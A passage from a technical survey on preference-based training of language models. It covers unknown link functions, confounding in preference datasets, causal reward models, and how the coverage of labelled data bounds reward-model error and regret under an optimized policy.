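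Standard GRPO also discards some of the scale, because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Chang and colleagues point out that the only success in a group of 16 gets the same boost whether it beats the rest by 1.0 or by 0.1. They dropped the division when training Rufus-Air to search the web, and the model did better at every matched evaluation. Training with the division doesn't maximize average reward, the quantity used to define regret.

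### What a wrong link does

Careless labelling shrinks large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones, so it changes their relative sizes as well as their unit. If a coin toss decides one label in five, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.78 and a true gap of 3 as 1.83.

A wrong link can even reverse a ranking. Suppose labellers barely notice small differences but almost always notice large ones, so that they favour the better response 56% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 75% when it is 1.5 and 94% when it is 2. One prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. The dataset compares A with C, C with D, and B with D.

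A Bradley-Terry fit sets D's reward to 0. C beats D 56% of the time, which gives C a reward of 0.24, and A beats C equally often, which gives A a reward of 0.48. B beats D 75% of the time, which gives B a reward of 1.10. The fitted model therefore places B 0.62 above A, although A is better by 0.5. More labels on the same three pairs would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

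Comparing A directly with D would expose the error. A beats D 94% of the time, which implies a gap of 2.76, but the chain through C implies a gap of 0.48. The two figures would agree if the link were correct. A team with one label per pair can run a similar check by grouping held-out pairs by predicted gap and comparing each group's predicted and actual win rates.

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) notes that preferences can form cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is a worse failure than a wrong link, because no assignment of rewards can represent a cycle under any increasing link.

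### Learning a policy when the link is unknown

Econometricians have studied choices with an unknown link since the 1970s, mostly to estimate the coefficients of a utility function. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, adapts their methods to learning a policy. The labels follow

P(a preferred to b, given x) = Φ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where Φ is an unknown increasing function. The target is the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed KL divergence, or budget, of the reference model.

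As in DPO, the method inverts the formula for the best policy π* to express differences in reward through probabilities. For some β,

r(x, a) − r(x, b) = β · t, where t = log( π*(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) − log( π*(b | x) / π_ref(b | x) )

So the chance of preferring a depends only on t, through an unknown increasing curve that absorbs β. Econometricians call this a single-index model. Each candidate policy implies a value of t for every labelled pair, so the learner can search for the policy whose values of t best explain the labels, without fixing the curve in advance. It then uses prompts alone to set how far to move from the reference model to meet the KL budget.

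Even if the curve is free, the labels determine t up to multiplication by a constant, provided the data contain enough different gaps between three or more responses to a prompt. This is because gaps add up. If A beats C by 1 and C beats D by 1, then A must beat D by 2, and a distortion that stretches large gaps more than small ones would break this sum. The unknown constant does not matter, because the KL budget fixes how far the policy moves.

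Kallus proposes three ways to fit the policy:

- Profiling finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy and picks the policy with the highest likelihood. It converges to the right policy, but without a proven rate.
- Orthogonalization estimates the curve by regressing the labels on t. Errors in the curve then enter the bound only through products of small errors, much as they do in a doubly robust score. For a simple class with complexity v, the error in the policy is of order √(v log n / n), up to the error in the curve.
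- Ranking compares pairs with other pairs. It looks for a policy under which t is higher in pairs where a won than in pairs where b won. It needs no curve but can converge slowly. In one rich class of policies, its error shrinks like n^(−1/12) while that of orthogonalization shrinks like n^(−1/4). With a million pairs these rates are 0.32 and 0.03.

The guarantees require that the best policy belong to the class searched, that the labelled prompts resemble deployed ones, and that the same link apply to every prompt and pair. Coverage is automatic if the reference model wrote the labelled responses, because the target stays close to that model. A more restrictive condition is that every response the reference model can give must have at least some fixed probability ε. The constant in the bound depends on ε, which is extremely small for whole texts. The theory therefore shows that an unknown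 link need not prevent learning, but it does not give a useful numerical bound for a language model.

Kallus tested the methods on labels simulated with a link function that averages two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. The percentages in the example with four responses come from this link at its largest shift. The first experiment had 10 possible actions, 1,000 labelled pairs and 1,000 repetitions. With no shift, the link was logistic and all methods did well. As the shift grew, DPO got steadily worse, profiling performed roughly the same, and orthogonalization did best throughout.

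The second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on pairs of its own responses to 5,000 prompts. A Skywork reward model served as the true reward, and the same family of links generated the labels. DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from logistic. The most stable alternative was a version of the ranking method that changes DPO's loss to compare pairs with pairs, although the ranking theorem does not cover that version. Kallus ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively. The experiments also do not show how far real labellers depart from the logistic link, which a team would have to check on its own data.

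### Confounding in preference data

When a developer samples responses from its own model, the responses are random given the prompt. Public datasets often lack this randomness or the random assignment of prompts to labellers.

The Arena data show why it can be hard to tell what preference labels measure. Visitors to the site write a prompt, see answers from two models and vote. In the version that Chang and colleagues examined, the preferred responses average 1,055 tokens and the rejected ones 624. Voters may like long answers, or better models may write longer answers and voters may like the better content. If length and quality nearly always increase together, more of this data will not separate their effects, and a policy trained on the resulting reward may learn to pad its answers.

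Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this effect with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, and generated labels from it. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction following ranged from 0 to 0.9. As the correlation increased, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so substantial correlation also occurs in data that wasn't selected to produce it.

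A different problem arises when the people who wrote the prompts also label the responses, because their expertise affects both the prompt and the preference, and the dataset does not record it. Medical experts, for example, ask specialized questions and may prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their votes can learn to reward jargon on medical topics, and a patient then gets an answer written for a doctor.

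Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built their main case study on this idea, using HH-RLHF, the dataset that supplied the prompts for Rufus-Air. People had judged helpfulness on requests for assistance in one half of the dataset, and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour in the other. An earlier team had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so each pair had a label for both objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% (random assignment) to 100% (as in the original data).

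Each training set had 30,000 pairs. All the reward models received the labeller's objective as an input. The basic model added it to the representation of the text. The adversarial model had a separate output for each objective, and its training penalized any internal representation from which a second network could predict the objective. The table gives accuracy on new pairs, averaged over five training runs.

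| Objective matches prompt type in training | Basic, matched pairs | Basic, mismatched pairs | Adversarial, matched pairs | Adversarial, mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As confounding increases, accuracy on matched pairs rises and accuracy on mismatched pairs falls toward chance. A team that tested only on data like its training data would rank the most confounded dataset among the best. The adversarial model helps as long as the data contain some mismatched pairs. At 100% confounding there are none, and it does no better than the basic model, because changing the architecture can't make up for the missing comparisons.

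The experiment records the labeller's objective, which real datasets seldom do, so it is easier than practice in that respect. The harm from having people label their own prompts depends on the developer's goal. Those labels are right if users will keep asking the same kinds of question and the developer wants to please whoever is asking. They mislead when one standard, such as harmlessness, has to apply to everyone's prompts.

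### A causal reward model

Some researchers try to solve the problem inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which splits the model's internal representation of a response into two parts. The first is intended to hold the causes of preference, and the second to hold irrelevant features such as length. CausalRM computes the reward from the first part only. Another network is trained to predict preferences from the second part, and training penalizes the representation when those predictions are accurate.

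In their clearest test, they added an irrelevant phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. A standard reward model's accuracy on dialogue fell from 70.6% with clean training data to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell from 72.3% to 70.6%.

CausalRM also led to better policies. After reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, the policy trained with it answered 74.0% correctly, compared with 72.5% for the policy trained with the next-best reward model, 67.8% for the one trained with the standard reward model, and 66.9% before RLHF.

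Calling the method "causal" overstates what it can guarantee, because nothing in the objective identifies which features cause preference. A planted phrase that predicts the label helps compute the reward, and the second network pushes predictive information out of the part that the reward ignores, so the phrase could in principle end up in the part that sets the reward. It mostly did not in this test, perhaps because training also limits how much information that part can carry. The test is good evidence about one kind of artefact, but it does not replace data in which the feature varies independently of quality.

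### Errors that more labels do not remove

Write V_r(π) for the value of a policy measured by the reward that the labels reflect, and V_u(π) for its value measured by the outcome the developer wants, on the same scale. The error in an estimated value then has two parts:

V̂(π) − V_u(π) = [ V̂(π) − V_r(π) ] + [ V_r(π) − V_u(π) ]

If the link is correct and coverage is adequate, the left bracket shrinks as labels accumulate, but the right bracket does not depend on the number of labels. The inequality that starts the econometric proofs bounds regret in the intended outcome by twice the largest value of the left bracket plus twice the largest value of the right. A bound of order 1/√n therefore covers only part of this regret.

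Suppose a long answer is worse than a short one by 0.1, but labellers favour length by 0.3. Their labels then show a gap of 0.2 in favour of the long answer. With 100 comparisons the standard error is about 0.2, so an analyst picks the short answer, correctly but by chance, about 16% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons the standard error is 0.02, and the analyst picks the long answer practically every time. Frauen and colleagues likewise note that when AI judges favour long responses, judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise.

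Several common checks cannot detect this gap. Held-out labels share the bias, so accuracy on them cannot reveal the gap. The reward model's score on new prompts, which Chang and colleagues tracked during training, cannot reveal it either, because it comes from the same reward model. Even a second reward benchmark may not help much. Liu and colleagues found that as reward models' scores on RewardBench, a popular test, rose from about 80% to over 90%, their results on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve.

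The gap becomes visible when a check brings in information from outside the labels, or breaks a correlation within them:

- **Compare reward with a measured outcome.** In the mathematical experiments by Yang and colleagues, the answers are right or wrong whatever the reward model predicts. A reward model called InfoRM was only 1.8 percentage points less accurate on preference pairs than the standard one. But the policy trained against it got 48.0% of problems right, far below the 66.9% it started from, while its predicted reward diverged from its true accuracy.
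- **Change one feature at a time.** A team can lengthen a response without adding content, or plant a stock phrase, and see whether the score moves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting labels on such pairs too, which would show whether people respond to the feature or only the reward model does.
- **Test on unusual combinations.** Examples are harmlessness judgements on ordinary requests, and pairs where the shorter answer is the better one.
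- **Relabel a random sample more carefully.** Experts with more time, search tools and a written definition of the intended outcome can judge pairs that already have labels. If they disagree with the original labels more often when the preferred response is longer, for instance, then length is part of the gap.
- **Look for damage elsewhere.** When Chang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They concluded that the reward model could not score those prompts reliably, and switched to HH-RLHF.

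A team can also inspect the preference data before training. Ai2, the institute that develops the open Olmo models, reports that the company Goodfire used Olmo's training pipeline to develop a method for predicting which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress.

For Rufus-Air, the outside evidence is mixed. After the RLHF stage, its win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which had no part in the training reward but may favor some of the same features in a response. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points, which suggests no obvious damage in those areas. But the stage was also meant to make responses harmless, and none of the paper's benchmarks measures harm.

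## Measuring whether the data cover the policy

Even if the labels measure the intended outcome and the link is correct, the reward model can be wrong about the optimized policy's responses, because the labelled data may contain few responses like them. Econometricians rule this out by assuming overlap. Text needs weaker conditions, which determine how much a small error on the labelled data can grow when the policy changes.

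### Why overlap fails for text

Overlap is a demanding assumption even with two treatments. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that in observational studies, extra covariates make unconfoundedness more plausible but also make treatment more predictable, which pushes propensity scores toward 0 or 1. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that overlap limits how far the average covariates of treated and untreated people can differ, and that this limit tightens as the number of covariates grows.

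With language models, long responses alone can cause the problem. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes compound. If training raises the probability of every token by 5%, say from 0.40 to 0.42, a response of 200 tokens becomes 1.05^200, or about 17,000, times as likely. To keep the ratio for the whole response below 10, the ratio per token would have to stay below about 1.012. Jiang and Xie (2025) call this the curse of horizon in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. If the ratio can reach c at each of H steps, it can reach c^H for the whole sequence, and their error bound for a weighted estimate of a policy's value grows like √(c^H/n).

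But the largest ratio can exaggerate the problem. Suppose a reference model writes 200 tokens by choosing between two words with equal probability each time, and a policy chooses the first word with probability 0.525. The response that repeats the first word 200 times is 17,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, but in practice neither will write it. Averaged over the policy's responses, the ratio is 1.0025^200, or about 1.65. If the policy chooses the first word with probability 0.75, the average is 1.25^200, or about 2 × 10^19. A useful condition must account for how often the policy writes responses with large ratios.

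### Conditions that replace overlap

Write w for the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response:

w(x, a) = π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)

The coverage coefficient is the average of this ratio over the policy's own responses:

C(π) = E_π[ w(x, a) ]

The coverage coefficient equals 1 for the reference model and is larger for any other policy. Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence. If a policy always gives the same response to a prompt, its coefficient on that prompt is one over the reference model's probability for that response. For example, if the reference model gives that response one time in 50, the coefficient is 50.

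The table lists the main conditions, roughly from strongest to weakest. B is a fixed number, Π is the class of policies searched, and π′ is the comparator policy.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Bounded ratios for all policies | w(x, a) ≤ B for every policy in Π, every prompt and every response |
| All-policy coverage | C(π) ≤ B for every policy in Π |
| Coverage within a KL ball | w(x, a) ≤ B for every policy with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε |
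| Single-policy coverage | C(π′) ≤ B |
| Feature coverage | ( E_π′[z] )² ≤ B · E_ref[z²] for every weighted sum z of the reward model's features |

Bounding the ratios by B for every policy in Π amounts to assuming overlap. If Π contains all the policies that always give one fixed response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/B.

All-policy coverage replaces the largest ratio with an average, but it must still hold for every policy in the class. Huang and colleagues associate it with algorithms that simply maximize the estimated reward, since these may select any policy in the class. Single-policy coverage concerns only the policy that the learner hopes to match. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the team can instead get a guarantee relative to a weaker policy that the data cover better.

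In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use the KL-ball condition to analyse RLHF with a KL penalty. The condition applies to fewer policies than all-policy coverage but limits the largest ratio instead of the average, so neither condition implies the other. They also point out that B may be enormous even when ε is small, a weakness of the condition, because a response with probability p under the policy can have a ratio as large as about e^(ε/p).

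Feature coverage applies when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Here z measures each feature relative to its average over the reference model's responses to the same prompt, because the labels determine only differences in reward. Single-policy coverage implies feature coverage with the same B, but the reverse is not true. Jiang and Xie stress that feature coverage requires the data to vary only in the direction of the policy's average features.

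### From error on the data to error under the policy

Let e(x, a) = r̂(x, a) − r(x, a) be the reward model's error on a response. Its average under a policy satisfies

E_π[e] = E_ref[w · e] ≤ √( E_ref[w²] ) · √( E_ref[e²] ) = √( C(π) · E_ref[e²] )

The left-hand equality holds because multiplying by w turns an average over the reference model's responses into an average over the policy's. The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. On the right, E_ref[w²] equals E_π[w] because one factor of w again switches the average to the policy's responses, and E_π[w] is C(π) by definition. The same steps work with |e| in place of e.

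The average reward error under π is at most √C(π) times the root-mean-squared error under the reference model. If the root-mean-squared error is 0.1, the bound is 0.13 for the policy that chooses the first word with probability 0.525, 1 for a policy with C(π) = 100, and about 500 million for the policy that chooses the first word with probability 0.75.

Preference labels determine each prompt's rewards only up to an additive constant, so an analyst can choose constants that make the error average zero over the reference model's responses to each prompt. The mean squared error in the inequality is then half the mean squared error in the predicted reward difference between two such responses.

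Even this quantity is hard to measure, because labels measure errors in predicted probabilities, and a small error in probability becomes a large error in reward when one response is much better. At a true reward gap of 3, the better response wins 95% of the time, and an error of one percentage point in that probability corresponds to an error of about 0.22 in reward.

The inequality leads directly to a regret bound. If π̂ has the highest estimated reward in a class that contains π′, its regret is at most the error at π′ plus the error at π̂:

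V(π′) − V(π̂) ≤ [ √C(π′) + √C(π̂) ] · √( E_ref[e²] )

Before training, π̂ is unknown, so a guarantee given in advance has to cover every policy that training might produce. Algorithms that rank policies by a lower bound on their value can remove the term for π̂ and need only single-policy coverage. After training, a team can estimate C(π̂) directly. The transfer inequality still applies to π̂, even though π̂ depends on the reward model, because the inequality holds for every policy at once.

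Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related bound that uses the correlation ρ between the reward model's score and the true reward on the reference model's responses. With both gains measured relative to the reference model, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward on its responses,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [ gain in score − √( (1 − ρ²)(C(π) − 1) ) ]

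Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the score by one standard deviation. The bound then guarantees an improvement only if C(π) is below 3.8. So even when a reward model looks good by ordinary standards, the bound guarantees improvement only for a small move away from the reference model, unless we know more about the reward model's errors.

### A response with probability one in a billion

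Suppose the reference model gives a particular response to a prompt with probability 10^(−9). After training, the policy gives that response with probability 0.1, and the probability of every other response falls by a tenth.

The ratio is 10^8 for the rare response and 0.9 for all others, so

KL = 0.1 × log(10^8) + 0.9 × log(0.9) ≈ 1.7 nats

C(π) = 0.1 × 10^8 + 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 10^7

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. The two measures of the same change differ so much because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, and that logarithm is only 18.4 for the rare response.

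Now suppose that the reward model overrates the rare response by 1 and is right about everything else. Its mean squared error under the reference model is one billionth. Its average error under the policy is 0.1, since the policy gives the rare response a tenth of the time. The transfer inequality gives

√( 10^7 × 10^(−9) ) = √0.01 = 0.1

The bound matches the actual error, so no better bound is possible using only the coverage coefficient and the mean squared error.

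A larger dataset would hardly help. A million labelled pairs for this prompt contain two million responses, and would have about a 0.2% chance of including the rare response. A held-out test set drawn from the reference model would almost certainly lack it too.

### When low training error implies low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves general theorems about this kind of example. It calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L. Error is measured as a fraction of the reward range, and regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The definition assumes that the policy is optimal for the reward model, with or without a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

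One result is reassuring. If the data distribution gives every prompt-response pair some positive probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. As the error approaches zero, the reward model has to become accurate everywhere, and eventually its best policy is nearly the true best. But without a penalty, in a problem with one step, the proof needs

ε < (L/√2) × (probability of the least likely prompt-response pair)

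or an even smaller value if the available policies do not span the full range of rewards. Fluri and colleagues show that this cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. With 10^470 possible responses, the least likely one has a probability of at most 10^(−470), and no dataset could show that a reward model is that accurate.

For fixed ε and L, the negative results concern any policy that has regret of at least L and whose responses have a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model can give these responses the highest scores and be correct on all others. Its average error is then below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under this reward model. Such a policy has a coverage coefficient above 1/ε.

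Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there are 100 bad policies, no two of which ever give the same response. However the team collects the data, the responses of at least one of these policies will make up no more than 1% of it. Fluri and colleagues argue that chatbots are in this position because a model can write a harmful answer in a huge number of styles. For example, it could replace every space with a cat emoji, and a reward model could give high reward to harmful answers in that style without noticeably raising its training error. They prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty, if every prompt has a bad response that is rare enough under the reference model.

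They also show that, without a penalty, a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. But the coefficients depend on the true reward, so a team cannot compute them for a real model.

In these theorems, "unsafe" means that a harmful reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does much better than its worst case, and that nobody yet knows how much the failures they analyse contribute to the problems observed in RLHF. The theorems do establish that certifying the optimized policy requires evidence about coverage or about how the reward model generalizes, in addition to low error on data like the training data.

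### How much generalization helps

The natural reply is that a real reward model cannot be wrong about only one response, because it computes scores from features that many responses share. A large error on a rare response should therefore come with errors on common ones, which training on the labels would correct.

For example, let the true reward be θz, where the single feature z has mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's responses. Suppose the one-in-a-billion response has z = 3, and the policy's other responses average zero. If the reward model is off by 1 on the rare response, its estimate of θ is off by one third, and its mean squared error under the reference model is one ninth instead of one billionth. Such an error would be easy to find with ordinary labels. The policy's average z is 0.3, so feature coverage holds with B = 0.09, although C(π) is still ten million. The bound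 on the average error is √(0.09 × 1/9), which is again 0.1.

Theory supports the reply under some assumptions. Jiang and Xie note that feature coverage can hold even when the probability ratio is infinite. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter coefficient that compares how much the features vary under two policies in every direction. This coefficient never exceeds the largest probability ratio and may be far smaller. Song and colleagues show that DPO can learn to prefer good responses missing from the data when responses share features, but may raise the probability of bad ones when responses don't share features.

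Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any method that learns only from pairs generated by the reference model, there are cases in which the KL divergence from the target policy to the learned one is at least of order C/n for large n, where C is their coefficient. The proof gives every response its own feature, so the bound shows how much poor coverage hurts when a reward model cannot generalize. It does not establish how well real reward models generalize.

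The experimental evidence is mixed. Laidlaw and colleagues optimized a language model against a small reward model and used a larger, more robust one as the true reward. The two models' scores were correlated on the starting policy's responses. After optimization without any penalty, the median true reward across five runs fell from 16.37 to 9.16. Shared features did not prevent overoptimization here. But the experiment put no limit on how far the policy could move, and its "true" reward was another learned model, which the researchers found could itself be exploited.

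In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's confounding experiments, accuracy fell close to chance only on combinations of prompt type and labelling objective that were rare or missing in training. This suggests that raw probability ratios overstate the danger when a policy expresses familiar content in new words, but that the danger is real when the policy combines features in ways not found in the data.

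Feature coverage is thus probably closer to the truth than C(π) for most responses, but it relies on an assumption that C(π) does not need. If the true reward depends on a feature that never varies in the labelled data, E_ref[z²] is zero for that feature, and no finite B is large enough for a policy that changes it. If the reward model does not represent the feature, the calculation will not reveal the problem. The cat-emoji style could easily be such a feature.

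### Estimating coverage from samples

A team that holds both the trained policy and the model that wrote the labelled responses can measure coverage without any new labels:

1. Sample responses from the trained policy to prompts that resemble deployed use.
2. For each response, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under both models and subtract. This gives log w.
3. Average log w to estimate the KL divergence, and average w to estimate C(π).
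4. Record the share of responses with w above several thresholds, such as 10, 100 and 10,000.

If the team generated the labelled responses at a low temperature, or allowed only the most likely tokens, the denominator of the ratio has to be each response's probability under those settings. A response that the settings made impossible has an infinite ratio.

The shares in the last step form a coverage profile, a term from *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues developed it to study how well a pretrained model covers the distribution of its training text, but the definition applies to any two distributions. They prove that the share of responses with w of at least N is at most KL/(log N − 1) for any N above e. In the one-in-a-billion example with N = 10^8, the limit is 0.1003 and the true share is 0.1, so a tenth of the policy's output can be poorly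 covered even when the KL divergence is only 1.7 nats. KL can also increase when coverage has not worsened. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the trained model's KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length while its coverage profile stayed the same.

The profile is useful because the coverage coefficient is hard to estimate. Suppose a policy gives some response with probability 0.001 and the reference model gives it with probability 10^(−12). That response alone contributes a million to C(π). A sample of 1,000 responses from the policy misses it 37% of the time, and the estimate may then be close to 1.

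Reusing the labelled responses, which come from the reference model, is worse. In the one-in-a-billion example, a million of them would almost certainly all have w = 0.9. Averaging w² would then give an estimate of 0.81, when the true coefficient is ten million. One warning sign is an average w below 1, its expected value under the reference model. Here the average is 0.9 because a tenth of the policy's probability lies on responses missing from the sample.

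Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by weighting samples from another. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that this takes about e^KL samples when log w is nearly constant over most of the target distribution. That condition fails in the one-in-a-billion example, where e^KL is only about 6.

They also prove that the usual check, estimating the variance of the weighted average from the sample, is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall within it, however different the two distributions are. The sample size in the theorem is extremely large, but the problem also appears in small examples. When they used 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout a run of a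 million samples, even when the actual error was not.

Effective sample size, another common summary, has the same weakness. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates it to the chi-squared divergence, with n samples having an effective size of roughly n/C(π). With a coefficient of 100, a million labelled responses have an effective size of about 10,000. In the one-in-a-billion example, the effective size is less than one, but calculating it from the observed weights would give the full million, because those weights are all equal.

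As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total. A share above about 0.01 suggests that the sample is too small. They also give a counterexample, with the same structure as the one-in-a-billion case. In their counterexample, every observed weight is equal and the check passes, even though the sample misses half of the target distribution.

A team can avoid most of these difficulties by sampling from the policy and splitting the error at a threshold N. If no reward error exceeds M in absolute value, then

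average absolute error under π ≤ M · (share with w ≥ N) + √( N · E_ref[e²] )

The second term follows from the transfer inequality, applied only to responses with w below N. Suppose that M is 1, the root-mean-squared error under the reference model is 0.01, and none of 1,000 sampled responses has a ratio of 100 or more. With 95% confidence, the true share of such responses is then below 0.3%, and the bound is 0.003 + 0.1, or about 0.10. Very rare responses could still make C(π) enormous, but they add little to this bound because the policy seldom gives them. In the one-in-a-billion example, about 100 of the 1,000 responses would exceed the threshold, so the team would know that a tenth of the policy's output has almost no support in the data.

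None of this is possible when the labelled responses come from unknown models, as they did for Rufus-Air, because nobody can compute the denominator of w. Using Rufus-Air's starting model in the denominator would measure how far the policy moved, but not whether the labels cover its responses. The remaining option is to estimate feature coverage from the reward model's internal representation of each response. The team can compare the average representation of the policy's responses with the variation among labelled responses to similar prompts. The result is trustworthy only if these features capture everything that matters.

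### Whole responses and single steps

Since ratios compound over a sequence, some researchers measure coverage one step at a time. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare a sequence-level coefficient with a step-level one. The sequence-level coefficient is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities of producing a whole sequence. The step-level coefficient is the largest ratio between their probabilities of reaching a given state at a given step and taking a given action there. It is never larger than the sequence-level coefficient and can be exponentially smaller.

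For the policy that chooses the first of two words with probability 0.75, C(π) for whole responses is about 2 × 10^19. But if the reward of each word depends only on the word and its position, the step-level coefficient is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. Such an additive reward requires only plenty of examples of each word in each position, which the data contain.

Jia and colleagues prove that step-level coverage helps even when people give each sequence a single label instead of labelling every step, provided that the true reward is a sum of step rewards and belongs to the class of reward models. The error in a policy's estimated value is then at most of order H^(3/2) · √( C_step · log|R| / n ), where H is the number of steps, C_step is the step-level coverage coefficient and |R| is the number of candidate reward models. They extend the result to preference labels and to DPO.

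Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study how having only one label per sequence affects regret. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, their algorithm has regret of order H² · √( C_step / n ), where C_step refers only to the comparator policy. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on H and n, and that having one label per sequence instead of one per step adds a factor of H. Preference comparisons give the same leading rate. For 200 steps, a C_step of 1.5 and a target regret of 20 out of a possible 200, the formula gives about six million labelled sequences, ignoring constants and logarithms. Replacing C_step with the sequence-level coefficient, 1.5^200, raises that number to more than 10^41.

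These results help with ordinary text only if a team assumes that the reward depends on some summary of the text that many different openings share, which is another form of the assumption behind feature coverage. When a language model writes a response, the state before each token is the prompt plus everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. The probability of reaching the last state and choosing the last token is therefore the probability of the whole response, and the two coefficients are equal.

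Agents that use tools are a more promising case. Two sequences of edits can leave a code repository with identical files, and if only the files matter afterward, data about one sequence are informative about the other. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise treat the two kinds of coverage as equivalent in standard RLHF and expect them to differ for multi-turn conversations and tool use.

The outcome must also be a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie study tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, and prove that any algorithm may need on the order of 2^H sequences for H steps, or about a billion for 30 steps, even when the step-level coefficient is a small constant. A test of an agent's final files can be written as such a sum, because the whole reward can be assigned to the last step. For a proof that counts only if every line is valid, this works only if the state records whether the earlier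 lines were valid.

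## Estimating a policy's value: reward model, weights or both

The effect of thin coverage depends on how a team uses its labels to estimate a new policy's value. The team can average the reward model's scores over responses sampled from the policy, which is the plug-in estimate. It can reweight the labelled responses to resemble the policy's output and average their labels. It can also combine the two, as a doubly robust score does, by using the weighted labels to correct the plug-in estimate.

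Standard RLHF uses the plug-in estimate. After the team fits the reward model, PPO and GRPO do not use the labels again. Reward error therefore enters regret at first order, so halving the error only halves its contribution to the regret bound.

### One response, three estimates

Suppose for simplicity that people rate single responses as good (1) or bad (0), and that a team has 10,000 rated responses to one prompt, all sampled from the reference model. The new policy always gives the same response. The reward model predicts an average rating of 0.8 for that response, but the true average is 0.6.

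If the reference model gives this response with probability 0.05, about 500 of the rated responses are copies of it. The three estimates are then as follows.

- **Plug-in.** The estimate is 0.8. A very flexible reward model would learn the right value from 500 ratings, but one that has to fit many other responses with the same parameters may not.
- **Weighting.** Each copy gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and every other response gets zero. The weighted average rating is right on average, with a standard error of 0.034.
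- **Doubly robust.** The team adds to 0.8 the weighted average of the reward model's errors on the copies. If 300 of the 500 copies have a rating of 1, this is

0.8 + 20 × (300 × 0.2 − 200 × 0.8) / 10,000 = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

With the bad reward model, the doubly robust estimate has a standard error of about 0.024, only slightly above the 0.022 it would have with a perfect reward model.

Suppose that the reference model gives the response once in 100,000 times. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 rated responses is a copy. All the weights are then zero, so the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate stays at 0.8. A standard error computed from the data would also be zero. If one copy does appear, its weight is 100,000 and the estimate jumps to 2.8 or −7.2, depending on the rating. The estimate still averages exactly 0.6 over many datasets, but its standard error is 1.67,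 far larger than the plug-in estimate's error of 0.2.

In general, the variance of the correction is approximately

(1/n) · E_π[ w(x, a) · (Y − r̂(x, a))² ]

where Y is the rating and w is the probability ratio. If no error exceeds 1, this is at most C(π)/n. The coverage coefficient thus appears in both approaches. For the plug-in estimate, √C(π) multiplies the reward model's error, but only in the worst case, and a reward model that generalizes well can do much better. The doubly robust estimate replaces that error with sampling noise of order √(C(π)/n). More labels reduce this noise, but good generalization can't remove it, because people's ratings vary even when the reward model is right.

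### A target that preference labels measure

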